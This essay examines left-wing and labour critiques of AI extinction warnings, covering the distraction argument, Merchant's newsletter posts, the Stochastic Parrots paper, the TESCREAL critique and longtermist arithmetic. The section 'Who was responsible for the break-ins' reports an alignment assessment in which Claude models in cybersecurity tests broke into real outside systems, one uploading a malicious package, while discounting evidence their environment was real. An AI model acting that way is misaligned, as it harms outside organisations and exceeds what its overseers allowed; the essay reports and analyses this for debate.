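In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) list four ways in which extinction talk might distract institutions from present harms: by increasing hype and investment, by letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, by helping companies turn the conversation to the future, and by leading politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each, they ask whether it happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether efforts to address present harms would suffer as a result. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". For example, they think a simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT both attracted it and caused the worry about extinction.

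Their best evidence that extinction talk has not distracted politicians comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement. They concede some distraction. For instance, someone worried about present harms might prioritise removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper is not neutral, though anyone can check the laws it relies on.

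Later events give critics some evidence against Swoboda and colleagues. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That autumn Newsom signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes, and two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. But his stated reason was that the bill's notification rules were too broad and would burden businesses using harmless tools. He had made a similar objection to the catastrophic-risk bill in 2024, when he worried about burdening the state's AI companies. Concern for business had blocked both kinds of law, which suggests that employers' influence is a greater threat to warehouse workers than Yudkowsky's influence is.

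The argument is stronger about funders. A foundation's budget is fixed, so a grant for research on controlling superintelligence can't also pay for a study of warehouses. Even here the third premise may fail, because a donor who gives money to prevent extinction might otherwise have given it to malaria research. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but they might have received more if nobody had worried about extinction.

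### Merchant's post of September 12

Four days after Coxon resigned, Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, answered readers who had been asking whether AI was going to kill everyone. He told them to worry instead about companies building "enormous engines of mass surveillance, extraction, and automation". He writes that these companies' systems have hacked other companies, generated kill lists for the government and gone on sale as replacements for workers, because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". He offers little argument against the risk of extinction itself. He describes the fear as AI becoming "sentient or semi-sentient", but the argument for extinction risk doesn't require sentience.

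In the post's subtitle, Merchant adds that the notion of extinction "may help fuel the movement" against the industry. The distraction argument assumes that attention is fixed, so that any time spent on extinction is taken from labour. If Merchant is right, fear of extinction can also bring in people who had not been following AI. Someone who first hears of Anthropic because its staff fear the end of the world may go on to ask who is paying for its data centres. Like Lichtenberg, Merchant thinks that existing grievances, including those about the companies' own conduct, helped Coxon to be heard.

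A day later, Merchant (2026) turned the warning against the companies in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*, asking why they are still building AI if they believe there is even an outside chance that it will kill everyone. A critic can ask this without believing the warning, and the question directs attention to the companies' motives and power.

The available evidence gives his hope only weak support. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group, while jobs and children mobilised them most. The researchers want policies to reduce catastrophic risks, and they recommend campaigning on everyday harms to win them. People worried about extinction are therefore choosing to talk about jobs, which is nearly the reverse of distraction. However, they ran the test in 2025, before any insider's warning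 had reached an audience like Coxon's.

By September 24 Merchant was less hopeful. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), he judged that the narrative was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He also thought it was sidelining Trump's story that AI is an instrument of American dominance and should not be restrained by regulation. If so, some of the attention that extinction gained came from a nationalist story that the Luddites like even less, rather than from labour.

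### Who was responsible for the break-ins

The hacks on Merchant's list are a test of his account of responsibility. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

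Much of this supports Merchant. People set the models to break into computers, gave them false information about where they were, and failed to cut the connection. But nobody directed them to attack real organisations, and a system that gave proper weight to the evidence would have stopped. His explanation therefore leaves out the models' own behaviour. The company remains responsible, and it still has to find out why the models didn't stop before it uses them again.

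Swoboda and colleagues discuss a more general version of Merchant's view, which they call the argument from human frailty. In this argument, AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and greed, so correcting these failings makes special work on superintelligence unnecessary. They reply that any technological harm can be traced to some human failing, and that doing so gives no guidance on what to fix. In the Claude cases, an engineer could have closed the connection without knowing anything about the model. But someone had to study the model to learn that it would explain away signs of reality, and AI safety researchers do this kind of work.

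The incidents don't show that AI is likely to exterminate anyone, either. The models pursued tasks that people had given them, too zealously and in the wrong place, and Anthropic did not report that they were trying to survive or gain power for themselves. Commentators drew opposite lessons from that summer's reports. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed by Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, maintains that the real risks lie elsewhere.

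Merchant is also confident that if people want to stop this form of AI, "we absolutely can". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it existed, since it might outwit them. They see no disagreement in principle about whether people could stop AI before then, and they regard the 2023 pause letter as an attempt to act while that was still possible. Merchant's confidence therefore doesn't count against doomers who want to stop now.

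### Sanders and the question of alliance

In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the best-known allies of American unions, hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". His guests included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) went through the recording with dismay. Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University.

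Maréchal mainly objected that the panel put "all the agency" in an imaginary future being and so excused the people who build, sell and profit from AI. She said that nobody in debates about nuclear weapons supposes that the bombs make decisions. The comparison works less well for software that people build to choose its own steps, as the Claude break-ins showed later that year. Her objection also does not fit Sanders, who blamed "the richest, most powerful people in the world" for building a runaway train in the first clip the hosts played.

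Bender also disliked the comparison with nuclear treaties, because in those governments make promises about their own conduct, whereas an AI treaty would have them promise to regulate private companies. But governments have already made such a promise in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges its members to pass laws binding private firms and to admit inspectors to commercial plants.

Hanna's complaint was closer to the distraction argument. She said Sanders mentioned labour and data centres only in asides before returning to doom. That may be true of the panel, but a few weeks earlier Maréchal had attended a press conference, which she thought excellent, where Sanders appeared with leaders of unions representing nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. He had therefore addressed both subjects within those weeks. Bender added that the Senate was already paying attention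 to extinction, since one of the nine AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023 was entirely about it. The other eight covered other subjects, including one on the workforce.

Maréchal's warning about alliances is harder to answer. She thinks progressives are falling for the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of AI safety, are quarrelling with the technology right, and she says they are pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. If a union joins a much richer partner, the partner may end up choosing the agenda, even if everyone involved is sincere. This distraction argument is better than the one about headlines because it is specific about who would do the diverting and how. One could test it by comparing what such coalitions demand before and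 after the money arrives.

Other writers on the left think the risk is worth taking. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* opposes the companies on both grounds. It argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it brings about extinction, and that "ruthless private companies" should not have such power over the future. A reader can accept this while thinking extinction very unlikely. Garrison Lovely goes further in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). He counts extreme disruption of the labour market among AI's existential risks and argues that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Eight days later, Jacobin published Seymour's essay, which called extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage.

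Such an alliance would come under strain if it began to succeed, because both camps can support the pause that Sanders and Casar propose without agreeing on which safeguards should end it. If a company proved during the pause that its next model would never resist its operators, many doomers would have what they asked for. But an Amazon worker facing dismissal by software that works exactly as Amazon intends would still have reason to object.

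## What the Luddites share with Bender, Gebru and the critics of longtermism

The Luddites have more in common with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias, labour exploitation and surveillance, than with any doomer. Some members of the two groups are on friendly terms. In a September 13, 2026 post, Merchant called Hanna a "friend of the Blood", after the title of his newsletter, and recommended her new video on myths about AI and labour. Gebru discussed a year of AI hype with the critic Paris Marx on the *Tech Won't Save Us* episode "AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems", and Marx later co-hosted another podcast, *System Crash*, with Merchant.

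### Stochastic parrots

The ethics camp's case against extinction talk rests partly on a theory of what language models do. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to probabilities drawn from its training text, without reference to their meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

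Bender (2024) explains that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but a model's training data contains only the forms. A model can't learn what its data leaves out. It can learn that "kettle" often appears near "boil", but it has no contact with actual kettles. If it produces a sensible paragraph about making tea, the reader supplies the meaning, because readers are used to fluent text having an author who means something by it.

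Much of the 2021 paper was about practical matters, such as the energy that large models use and the prejudices in datasets too big for anyone to document. Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on ethical AI, lost her job in a dispute over the paper. Google's managers wanted her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna works. The quarrel with the doomers is also partly personal. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation in 2023, Gebru recalled that Hinton had told CNN her concerns were minuscule compared with his.

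If Bender's theory about understanding is right, it is a mistake to ask what a language model wants. The theory is a good reason to doubt stories about scheming minds, but a much weaker reason to think the systems are harmless, because software can do damage without understanding anything. Once a company lets a model's output run as commands on a computer, a command to delete a database will delete it whether or not the model knows what "delete" means.

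In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), Hanna and Bender made the stronger claim that chatbots can't reason, and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys. They also complained that OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret, so nobody could check its claim that the model solved problems missing from that data. That was a fair complaint at the time, but it doesn't apply to the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, because there was no earlier proof for the training data to contain. If the system still understood nothing, then a lack of understanding tells us little about what a system can do. This is less of a problem for Merchant because most of his arguments hold even if the machines are mediocre, although his September 13 post also recommended a "takedown" of mathematical proofs by language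 models.

### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited the parrots paper as evidence of AI's risks to humanity, and the paper's four authors objected within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that the letter favoured the priorities of the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

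DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Merchant likewise held the people and corporations deploying AI responsible when he wrote about the AI break-ins of 2026. The statement mainly disputed the reasons for the pause. The subtitle of *Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models can be too big, and a halt to building bigger ones would have served some of the paper's aims.

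The two groups agree most closely about labour. Hanna and Bender describe employers who lay off staff and then rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output. Merchant reports almost exactly the same thing happening to translators. Hanna and Bender also write about the contractors who label violent and abusive text so that companies can filter it out. In Kenya, some workers labelling text for OpenAI's filters earned as little as $1.32 an hour.

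Bender and Hanna developed the argument in a book, *The AI Con* (2025), which grew out of their podcast mocking inflated claims about AI. They think that doomers and boosters, the people who promise that AI will bring abundance, both overestimate the technology's power. This is close to Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype. Bender and Hanna advise readers to ask what a system automates and who benefits, much as Merchant asks whom machinery serves. But they also want policy to rest on peer-reviewed research, and they accuse doomers of citing "junk science" from company laboratories. Merchant's evidence, which is largely workers' own accounts, wouldn't meet that standard either.

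### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru's other argument, about the people who build AI, appears in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which she and the philosopher Émile Torres published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Engineers normally test a product against the job it is for, and Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do this for a system meant to do everything. One of their examples is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised for summarising academic papers, solving mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it was giving users authoritative-sounding nonsense.

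Gebru and Torres then ask why so many people want to build such a thing. They attribute this desire to seven movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. The people in the table are among those listed in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is based on the paper.

| Movement | Central idea | Associated people |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
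| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should expand without limit, through technology and free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass people and transform history | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Humanity's successors should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
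| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill |

Gebru and Torres also argue that transhumanism descends from eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers hoped to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and California sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 until 1979. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals would choose to enhance themselves with new technology, and argue that the old attitudes survive. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will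 have more children than intelligent ones, among the existential risks. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system that took points away from people with an average IQ.

The movements also share members and money. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and took part in the extropian movement, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and was an early backer of DeepMind. Thiel, Musk, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI at its founding in 2015. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year or so of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

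Gebru and Torres conclude that hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse both drive the pursuit of AGI. Like Seymour, Gebru sees OpenAI as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. In Truthdig's transcript she adds that the cycle repeated when people who distrusted OpenAI left to found Anthropic. In Merchant's account of doom marketing, fear attracts customers, whereas Gebru and Torres say that it motivates the builders and their backers, who must therefore be at least partly sincere. Anthropic's early funding fits their account better, because most of its first investors put in their money before it had released a chatbot, and some already shared its fears. Worry about AI has therefore helped to finance AI, even if it has never attracted customers.

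### The longtermist calculation

Longtermism is the part of the bundle that sets moral priorities by counting possible future people as well as those alive today. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital minds. Torres contrasts this figure with the 1.3 billion people now living in poverty, as measured by deprivations such as poor health and poor schooling.

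Suppose a donor can either lift all 1.3 billion people out of poverty for certain or reduce the chance of human extinction by a tiny amount *p*. Suppose also that the donor values securing one future life as much as lifting one person out of poverty. The expected number of future lives secured is *p* × 10⁵⁸. If *p* is 10⁻⁴⁰, that is 10¹⁸ lives, about 770 million times the number of people the donor could have lifted out of poverty. The two choices are equal only when *p* falls to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴⁹, roughly the chance of correctly calling 162 coin tosses in a row.

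Nobody can tell whether a donation reduces the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁴⁰ or increases it by the same amount, yet the result depends on this. Many philosophers also doubt that people who never come to exist have lost anything. Torres, a former longtermist, worries that people could use the arithmetic to excuse harm, since almost any harm is small compared with 10⁵⁸ lives. Bostrom once described the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Gebru adds that this way of thinking suits billionaires because it lets them see themselves as saviours of humanity without giving up their money or attending to the people they exploit.

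In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan replies that longtermists don't act on such calculations. When a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else in an argument, philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, and longtermists generally treat it as a paradox to solve. Effective altruism's large funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan also points out that most people who worry about AI expect it soon and don't think the danger is remote.

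If they are right about that, their case doesn't depend on longtermism. About 8 billion people are alive today, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average, without counting anyone unborn. Someone who believes Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade has ample reason to worry about people alive now. To refute him, a critic who rejects longtermism would still have to show that his figure is far too high.

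Longtermist arithmetic also fits badly with the claim that longtermism drives the race to build AGI. In 2003 Bostrom argued that, because the future is so long, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. A longtermist who took this seriously would build AGI very slowly. To justify hurrying, a company must also hold the belief Seymour describes, that worse people will otherwise build it.

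### Whether the label explains anything

Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label has a use. Torres and Gebru apply it to both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that slowing that research will cause deaths. The two men do share assumptions that would surprise most people, for instance that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements would look to a medieval peasant like small differences within liberal democracy.

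The TESCREAL label doesn't show whether someone wants to build AGI or ban it, just as a belief in elections doesn't show how an American will vote. Brennan complains that Torres treats people who share the premises of a debate as if they held all the same beliefs. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru and Torres anticipate some of this. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, notes that they concede not everyone pursuing AGI holds these views. Gebru also said that neither Hinton nor Bengio had been part of the bundle. She thinks Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, but two of the most prominent people warning of extinction still came to the idea from outside the bundle.

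The eugenic ancestry can't settle whether AI is dangerous, even if Gebru and Torres have every detail right. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software, and his motives don't make their results false. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern for safety, but a superintelligence might still kill everyone even if the accusation is true.

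The critics can answer that they are also asking whom to trust with power. A company that built an obedient superintelligence would have to decide what it should do and for whom, and people who rank others by IQ are a poor choice to make that decision. This argument is serious, and the Luddites would recognise it, but it depends on what those people believe now. Cremer's account of the scoring system is relevant evidence about an institution within the movement, while Huxley's presidency of a society more than sixty years ago is very weak evidence about Amodei. The argument also gives doomers another reason to oppose the race, since they can distrust the machine's owners as well as the machine.

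### Indulgences and "end times fascism"

Ongweso brings the same themes into Luddite writing. In one essay he describes AI as a means of attack for eugenics and "political shock therapy", and in another, from April 2025, he discusses how the trade in DNA data can make "natural" hierarchies respectable again. In a third he connects AI with the control of labour and the limits of theories about surveillance capitalism. Ongweso usually writes about political economy, whereas Gebru and Torres look for eugenics mainly in the beliefs of AGI's founders and funders.

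In June 2025 Ongweso published *AI, indulgences, and the false promise of salvation* in The Tech Bubble, revisiting his own earlier arguments through Martin Luther's criticisms of indulgences. The medieval Church sold indulgences as a way to reduce the punishment for sins, and Luther complained that buyers came to feel secure without repenting. Ongweso's subtitle refers to the "moral externalities" of the AI economy, meaning harms that fall on people outside a transaction. The comparison fits the promise that AI will cure disease or end poverty, because a company collects money now and promises the benefits later, while some of the harm falls on data labellers in Kenya. It fits warnings of extinction less well, unless the company also presents itself as the one that will save everybody.

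Merchant made that connection in his September 13 post, which introduced an interview with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor about their book *End Times Fascism*. Klein and Taylor had used the phrase in the Guardian in 2025 for an alliance between the nationalist right and technology billionaires who expect catastrophe and plan to survive it behind borders or in bunkers. Merchant wanted to know how some of the richest men alive had gained power by "forecasting and manipulating end times visions like the AI apocalypse". He also asked why the companies don't stop. Gebru and Torres's explanation is that the builders expect paradise if AI doesn't kill everyone.

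"End times fascism" poorly describes many of the people who raised the alarm that month. A billionaire with a bunker expects to survive the disaster, whereas those who warn of extinction think nobody would, and Coxon gave up unvested shares to try to prevent extinction. The phrase better fits a company or politician that uses the prospect of catastrophe to claim special powers. To tell whether one is doing that, we would have to look at what it asks for.

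### Where the groups part

Merchant and Sadowski start from conflicts between workers and owners. Bender starts from linguistics and Gebru from computer science, and Torres left longtermism after studying population ethics and the history of utopian movements that turned violent. These critics therefore look for different evidence. Merchant collects workers' stories, while Gebru and Torres read manifestos and trace donations. DAIR comes closest to combining the approaches. DAIR's *The Real Harms of AI Systems* explains that the institute's researchers draw attention to exploited data workers, map surveillance around the world and counter hype.

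Their remedies differ. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a defined purpose that engineers can test. Software that accurately times warehouse workers would meet that standard. Gebru might well oppose it anyway as exploitative, but Merchant would object even to a harmless version if the workers had no say in adopting it. If a co-operative of translators voted to use a general-purpose chatbot, the vote would satisfy Merchant's demand for democratic control, but Gebru and Torres would still consider the chatbot unsafe. Torres, though a fierce critic of the doomers, goes further than either Gebru or Merchant and, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to the Luddites'.
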